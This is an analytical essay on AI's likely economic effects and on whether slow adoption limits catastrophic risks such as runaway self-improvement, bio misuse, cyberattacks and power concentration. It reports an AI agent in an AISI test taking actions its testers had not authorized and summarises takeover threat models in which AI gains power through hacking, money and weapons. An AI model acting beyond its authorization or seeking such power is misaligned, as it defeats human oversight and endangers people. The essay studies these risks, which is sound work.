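The economic historian Paul David described how factories adopted electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to the machines. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft. Machines still had to stand where the shaft could reach them, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. In the 1910s, smaller motors and better wiring gave each machine its own power. Owners could then lay out the factory to suit the product, and the assembly line followed.

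Reis's *We're in 1905* cites figures from David's later work with Gavin Wright. Trend productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929, about 40 years after electric power first came to factories. Over ten years, the earlier rate raises productivity by 16% and the later one by 64%.

People usually cite this history to show that AI's benefits will come late, but it also suggests that they will be large. Aghion and Bunel compare growth before and during two earlier booms:

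| Boom | Productivity growth before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in Europe, 1921–32 | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| Computers in the United States, 1996–2007 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

If AI matches these, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth for about a decade, at least 12 times Acemoglu's figure. Rich economies will still be far from double-digit growth, and the extra growth will stop once everyone has adopted the technology.

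How much of the delay remains depends on the year from which it is measured. Aghion and Bunel measure it from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, so a 30-year lag ends about now. Measured from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the same lag ends in 2052. The history of electricity doesn't show which starting date is right. *Making AI Inevitable* argues that much of the wider debate is likewise more about how to interpret the history of technology than about the technology itself.

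### Institutions as the speed limit

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), an essay announcing a new research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities.

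Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. They say many AI executives expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, while other people treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Their example is medicine, where an enthusiast says AI will soon cure nearly all diseases and a sceptic answers that clinical trials take years. They agree that trials are an obstacle, but ask whether trials could be faster, for instance if computer simulations replaced some of the testing.

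A hypothetical example shows why they think this is the useful question. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI cuts discovery time to zero, patients wait eight years instead of twelve. If regulators and researchers also find a safe way to halve the testing time, the wait falls to four. AI could also supply many more drug candidates, which would eventually lead to more new drugs each year, but only if hospitals could run more trials.

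Their position is hard to refute because it gives no dates. Even a transformation within ten years would be compatible with it if institutions reformed quickly. They do make a testable claim about capability, which is that the gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks is growing. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

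### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

Factories could benefit from electricity only after power stations, cables, new motors and often new buildings were in place, but anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use AI. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it released ChatGPT.

AI can also help install itself. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, an AI agent can train the staff and write the software that connects it to a company's old databases. Companies that won't change may lose customers to new ones organised around AI from the start, much as department stores lost business to online shops. oliviahelens adds in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start is weak evidence about what comes later, because even an unprecedented technology could begin slowly.

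Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three years. But a computer cost thousands of dollars, and people who bought one used it a lot, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free and then stop using it. A billion users is good evidence that access is no longer an obstacle, but little evidence of how much work they do with AI.

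The argument that AI can install itself is stronger, because the need for redesign is what slowed the adoption of electricity. How much time AI saves depends on which steps are slow. Writing the software for a new claims system at an insurance company may take a year, and AI can shorten that a great deal. The company also has to persuade its regulator, decide who is liable for mistakes, and get managers to agree to changes that may cost them their jobs. AI can prepare documents for these decisions, but people still have to make them.

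### How much work firms do with AI

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four national surveys, and for years the answers from the American and British panels have tracked official output and employment figures.

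| Measure | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use any AI, four countries | 69% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 |
| American firms in the same survey | 78% | November 2025 |
| American businesses that use AI, Census Bureau | 18% | December 2025 |
| Executives' own use, four countries | 1.5 hours a week | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 |
| American employees' use | 1.8 hours a week | December 2025 |
| Firms reporting any effect on productivity in three years | 11% | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 |

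The two American adoption rates are so far apart that neither means much without its definition. Surveys differ in what they count as AI, how they word the question and how many small firms they include. Hours of use are more informative. Using AI for 1.8 hours in a 40-hour week is 4.5% of working time, already slightly more than the 4% of tasks that people do with AI by 2030 in Anthropic's "modest" scenario. The comparison is loose because time spent using a chatbot doesn't measure how much work the chatbot does.

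AI use is growing quickly. British executives went from using it 0.9 hours a week to 1.4 in about nine months. If American employees' use grew at that pace, AI would take up 30% of their working time by early 2029, about a year before it does 30% of tasks in the "extreme" scenario. Growth from such a low base seldom lasts that long, but the hours recorded so far don't rule the scenario out.

Most of this use is by individuals, who fit AI into jobs that otherwise stay the same. A lawyer who drafts letters with a chatbot saves a little time, whereas a law firm that has AI read every contract first, and charges by the contract instead of by the hour, has changed its core work. Baslandze and colleagues found that adoption is widespread but shallow, and that most firms mainly pay for subscriptions. The typical firm has added little equipment per worker, but investment in new capital provides about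 half of the growth in Anthropic's "extreme" scenario. Stefano Scarpetta, the OECD's chief economist, told Reuters that businesses make only limited use of AI in their core functions, according to Financial Express. He sees "a large gap between exposure and actual use".

### What has happened to productivity

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years. Most (89%) reported no effect. The average gain was 0.29%, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. The gain was largest in information and communications, at 0.8% among British firms.

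The same executives expect much more from the next three years:

| | Past three years | Next three years | Next three years, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four countries | +0.29% | +1.4% | about 0.5 points |
| United States | between +0.24% and +0.29% | +2.25% | 0.75 points |

If the American executives are right, AI will soon be adding almost as much to growth as computers did in the boom that began in 1996. The gain would also easily exceed Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity over ten years, which corresponds to about 1.1% more output per worker. About half of the gain that executives expect would come from employing fewer people. Executives have predicted their own sales well a year ahead, but nobody knows whether they can predict the effects of a new technology.

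The past gains look small even for the little time that people spend with AI. If AI takes up 4.5% of working hours and saves a quarter of that time, American productivity should have risen by about 1.1%, roughly four times what executives report. Some of the difference may come from the survey, which offered a choice between no effect, an effect below 5% and a larger one. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% could easily have chosen "no effect". Workers may also keep the time they save for themselves, and sales per employee rise only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people. Baslandze and colleagues found a similar gap between the gains executives perceive and those in revenue, and think the revenue gains are probably delayed. Yotzov and colleagues finished their survey in January 2026, before most of the year's improvements in AI models.

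National statistics can't settle the question yet. American output per hour fell by more than 1% in 2022 and rose by more than 2% in 2024, and an effect of 0.1 percentage points a year would be too small to detect among swings of that size. Era Dabla-Norris of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) told Reuters that the evidence of economy-wide gains is so far much weaker than the scale of investment might suggest. An effect as large as the computer boom's should show up in official figures after a few years, so if it hasn't appeared by about 2030, the executives were too optimistic.

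Official bodies expect an effect of roughly that size. The IMF thinks AI could add up to 0.5 percentage points a year to world growth if countries adopt it effectively, and the OECD expects 0.4 to 1.2 points of productivity growth a year in its member countries, Financial Express reports. OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief start from Acemoglu's method and get 0.3 to 0.9 points a year for total factor productivity, according to the abstract quoted in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か* (2025). The OECD's 0.4 to 1.2 point range may be higher because it is for output per worker, which also rises when firms invest in more equipment.

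### Call centres

Researchers have tracked the use of AI longest in customer service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who didn't. The assistant read the customer's messages and suggested replies, and the agent decided what to send.

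Agents with access to the AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. The gain grew with practice and levelled off at about 25% after three months. New and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced hardly improved. This was apparently because the assistant was trained on the best agents' conversations and spread their methods to the others.

Early attempts to fully automate customer service have gone less smoothly. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of customer chats and doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive said the focus on cost had hurt quality, and the company began recruiting people again.

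Call-centre employment has fallen, but by less than the trial might suggest. If agents resolve 25% more problems an hour, a company needs 20% fewer hours to resolve the same number. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that call centres worldwide employed 5.3% fewer people than in December 2023, when employment peaked after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, though that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. In the Philippines, contact centres and similar businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association.

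Customer service workers hold a little under 2% of American jobs and receive a little over 1% of wages. If every one of them became 25% more productive, Acemoglu's formula says that productivity in the whole economy would rise by

0.012 × 0.25 × 0.6 ≈ 0.2%

where 0.6 is labour's share of income. To match the 0.8 points a year of the computer boom, AI would have to do the same for four or five occupations of that size every year.

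## What the limits mean for catastrophic risk

If companies take decades to reorganise around AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the economy will change slowly. Slow change alone doesn't show that AI poses no catastrophic danger in the meantime, though some people infer this. The inference holds only if whatever limits growth also prevents catastrophes, which isn't true of every technology. Nuclear weapons have added almost nothing to the world's output, yet they could kill hundreds of millions of people.

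The inference does have some force. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, argues that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity's existence in the same circumstances in which it would raise living standards enormously. If growth disappoints because AI turns out to be weak, the danger therefore falls too. If growth disappoints because firms are slow to use capable AI, the danger may not fall at all. It also depends on the threat:

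| Threat | Limits that would have to hold for it to fail | Limits that hardly matter |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves itself quickly and escapes control | Scarce compute for research, ideas that get harder to find, slow physical experiments | Slow adoption by ordinary firms |
| People gradually lose influence | Slow adoption, high costs, work that only people can do | Limits on self-improvement |
| Biological misuse | Practical laboratory skill | Slow adoption, weak consumer demand |
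| Cyberattack | Good defences and fast recovery | Shortage of robots, slow adoption by firms |
| A few people gain too much power | Their need for other people's cooperation, rivals who keep up | High cost of compute, which can make it worse |

### AI that improves itself and escapes control

The best-known version of this threat comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that a self-improving AI could quickly become far more intelligent than people and gain lasting dominance over the world. A very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Slow adoption elsewhere would not protect against this, because all the self-improvement could happen inside one laboratory.

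Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the first step. The hypothesis says that AI's intelligence will grow ever faster until it exceeds ours by several orders of magnitude. He argues as follows:

1. This is an extraordinary claim, so it needs very strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, the first doubling of intelligence takes seven and a half months, and within a year and a half intelligence is heading for infinity.
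2. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
3. A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
4. Resources and the laws of physics eventually stop any kind of rapid growth.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.
6. The leading defences of the hypothesis don't overcome these doubts.

Thorstad concludes that nobody should place substantial confidence in the hypothesis at present, though he doesn't call it impossible.

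Good evidence supports the second premise. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. But models of self-improvement already account for such declines. In the idea production equation, progress still speeds up if *λ* exceeds *β*, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the two are about equal. Thorstad adds that even a small decline in research productivity compounds over many rounds of improvement. Growth in research effort also compounds, so the premise alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

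The third and fourth premises rule out endless acceleration, but a long burst could still be dangerous. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the whole becomes ten times faster. In AI research, that would fit a decade of progress into a year, though scarce compute could limit the speedup to much less.

For the fifth premise, Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, though few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites research in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings. But chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds.

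Thorstad invites defenders to name a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. METR's task length is a candidate, since it rose about 1,400-fold in a little over three years. Task length may not measure intelligence, though, and past growth doesn't show that the trend will last.

Thorstad is most persuasive on the sixth premise. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, and his evidence is the gap between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, is weak evidence about later growth. Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as research effort divided by the difficulty of further progress. He argues that difficulty could fall, partly because computers kept improving under what he takes to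 be roughly constant research effort. But the research effort behind better chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. METR's measurements at Anthropic are better evidence than either argument, but a doubled pace is still far short of an intelligence explosion.

### Danger without an explosion

Rejecting the singularity hypothesis doesn't rule out catastrophe, because AI might escape control after years of ordinary progress. Thorstad welcomes arguments for this possibility, such as Joseph Carlsmith's, in which AI gains power through hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. But he thinks they face three extra difficulties. Slower progress gives people and rival AI systems time to respond. Less powerful AI may be unable to destroy humanity even if it tries. And if the danger is distant, today's safety research may not apply to the systems that eventually pose it.

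The second hurdle is the highest. Thorstad cites the view that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fail, so an AI that can hack banks or misfire missiles isn't necessarily an extinction threat. The third hurdle looks lower than it did in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported a test in which an AI agent took actions its testers had not authorized.

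Slow physical experiments are another obstacle. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that to cause a catastrophe quickly, a superintelligent AI would need to have the necessary knowledge or acquire it quickly, use it to gain control of something dangerous, and misuse that control. Intelligence helps it choose the right experiment but doesn't make the experiment run faster. In Luuk's simulation, even a perfect chooser of experiments needed 902 units of time when tests were physical and 9.4 when they were digital. He assumed that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one, so the simulation illustrates his argument more than it tests it.

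Luuk accepts that this obstacle does little to stop purely digital attacks. It also does nothing if people have already put the AI in charge of something dangerous.

### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control without any AI rebelling. Governments and employers have to take workers into account partly because they depend on workers' labour and taxes. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* warns that if machines did most of the work, wages might stop being a reliable way to share out what the economy produces. Ordinary people could then lose bargaining power along with their pay.

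Economic limits do more to prevent this threat than any other. If the tasks left to people stay essential, as in the main example from Aghion, Jones and Jones, workers will keep most of the income and stay economically important for a long time. If AI can also do those tasks cheaply, workers lose this protection, and it makes little difference whether AI took two years or thirty to reach that level.

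Influence doesn't depend only on wages, though. A government could let AI guide a few important decisions, such as whom to investigate or when to use force, while most firms hardly used it. AI that recommends and persuades can also change what people want, so they might have less and less say in what they ask for even as they get more of it.

### Misuse for biological weapons

A person who wants to cause harm needs only access to a model and the ability to act on its advice, whether or not the economy adopts AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that ability matters. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without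 some of the usual safeguards.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn practical skills better by watching than by reading. A lack of physical skill therefore limited what these novices could do with AI.

The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit from AI. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. People with AI tended to get further through the intermediate steps, and Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They warn against treating the result as a worst case, since models and users have both improved.

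By contrast, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, says AI models are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously out of their reach. The two findings are compatible if AI helps more with some tasks than with others. Neither provides much evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked. The limit would prevent this threat only if it held for the most skilled people who might want to do harm.

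### Cyberattacks

The need for physical skill offers no such protection against cyberattacks. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, while an older model never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

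Real attacks would usually be harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, that no security team was responding, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

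Criminals are already using AI agents. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks with autonomous tools, and some of these attacks had disrupted organisations' services. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* says the attackers mostly exploited old weaknesses, but did so much faster. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that they often use cheap open models. A shortage of robots or slow adoption by ordinary firms would not stop such attacks.

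Digital attacks can still do physical damage, because software controls power grids, dams and refrigeration. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. It also cites a National Cyber Security Centre estimate that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations almost $20 billion a year, roughly half a percent of the country's output. These harms are serious, but a catastrophe would require many essential systems to fail together and stay down. The most important limits are therefore how well organisations defend themselves and how fast they can recover.

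### Concentration of power

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could weaken this check on power by doing their work. A shortage of robots would preserve part of the check, since a government would still need people to patrol streets and guard prisons. The shortage would do less to protect people from surveillance or propaganda, which AI can carry out from a data centre.

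Some economic limits make this threat worse. If the best models cost hundreds of billions of dollars to build and run, few organisations can own them. Slow adoption could also help the first companies or governments to use AI well, because their rivals would take years to catch up.

Limits on self-improvement work in the other direction, because they keep the leader's advantage smaller. If software improves threefold a year, a six-month lead gives a 1.7-fold advantage in efficiency. If progress were ten times as fast, the same lead would give a 243-fold advantage, and rivals might never catch up. In 2025 open models lagged the best closed ones by six to ten months in AISI's cyber tests, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. Good open models make it harder for one company to dominate, but they also give more people the means to attack.

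### How much risk growth is worth

Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simple model, AI raises consumption by *g* a year but carries a risk *δ* of killing everyone for each year of use. Society should continue as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption. For the average American, *v* is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth, a 1% yearly risk passes the test (6% is less than 10%) and a 2% risk fails it (12% is more). Jones made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off.

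In the model, a smaller boost to growth from AI is a reason to accept less risk, not a reason to think AI is safe. The highest yearly risk worth accepting is *g*/6, where *g* is the growth AI adds. That is about 1.7% if AI adds ten percentage points of growth, but only 0.4% if it adds 2.5 points, roughly what Moll and Imas expect.

Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting. The answer depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, but when it is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become.

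| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they give people more years to enjoy instead of more goods in each year. In the last column, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years. That benefit could arrive slowly if new treatments still had to go through years of trials. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many would disagree.

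In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. After allowing for the chance that safety spending achieves little, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or about $300 billion for the United States, is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. The case for this spending doesn't depend on an economic boom. It fails mainly when the risk is very low and the spending is ineffective.

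### When delay helps

Jones notes that it may be best to delay using AI until safety research has made it less dangerous. Thomas Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* adds this option to Jones's model. After Houlden corrected an error in his code in 2025, a pause turned out to be the best choice under some assumptions.

Delay can also prolong the danger. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on a "time of perils", in which a society is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. They suggest that growing quickly may be safer because it shortens this period. If the risk is 0.5% a year, the total risk is 4.9% over ten years and 9.5% over twenty. Doubling the length of the period therefore lowers the total risk only if the extra time cuts the yearly risk by more than half.

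The benefit depends on how people use the time. If they take slow growth as proof that AI is weak, they may not prepare at all. Engadget reports that after AISI's results, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Dangerous abilities also spread as open models catch up. Jones observes that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are rare, but AI models are easy to copy.

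Slow adoption may even favour attackers. A hospital has to find the money, test new software and train its staff before AI can help defend its network, while a criminal can download a free tool and start the same day. The NCSC wants organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, but attackers still get in through some that are years old.
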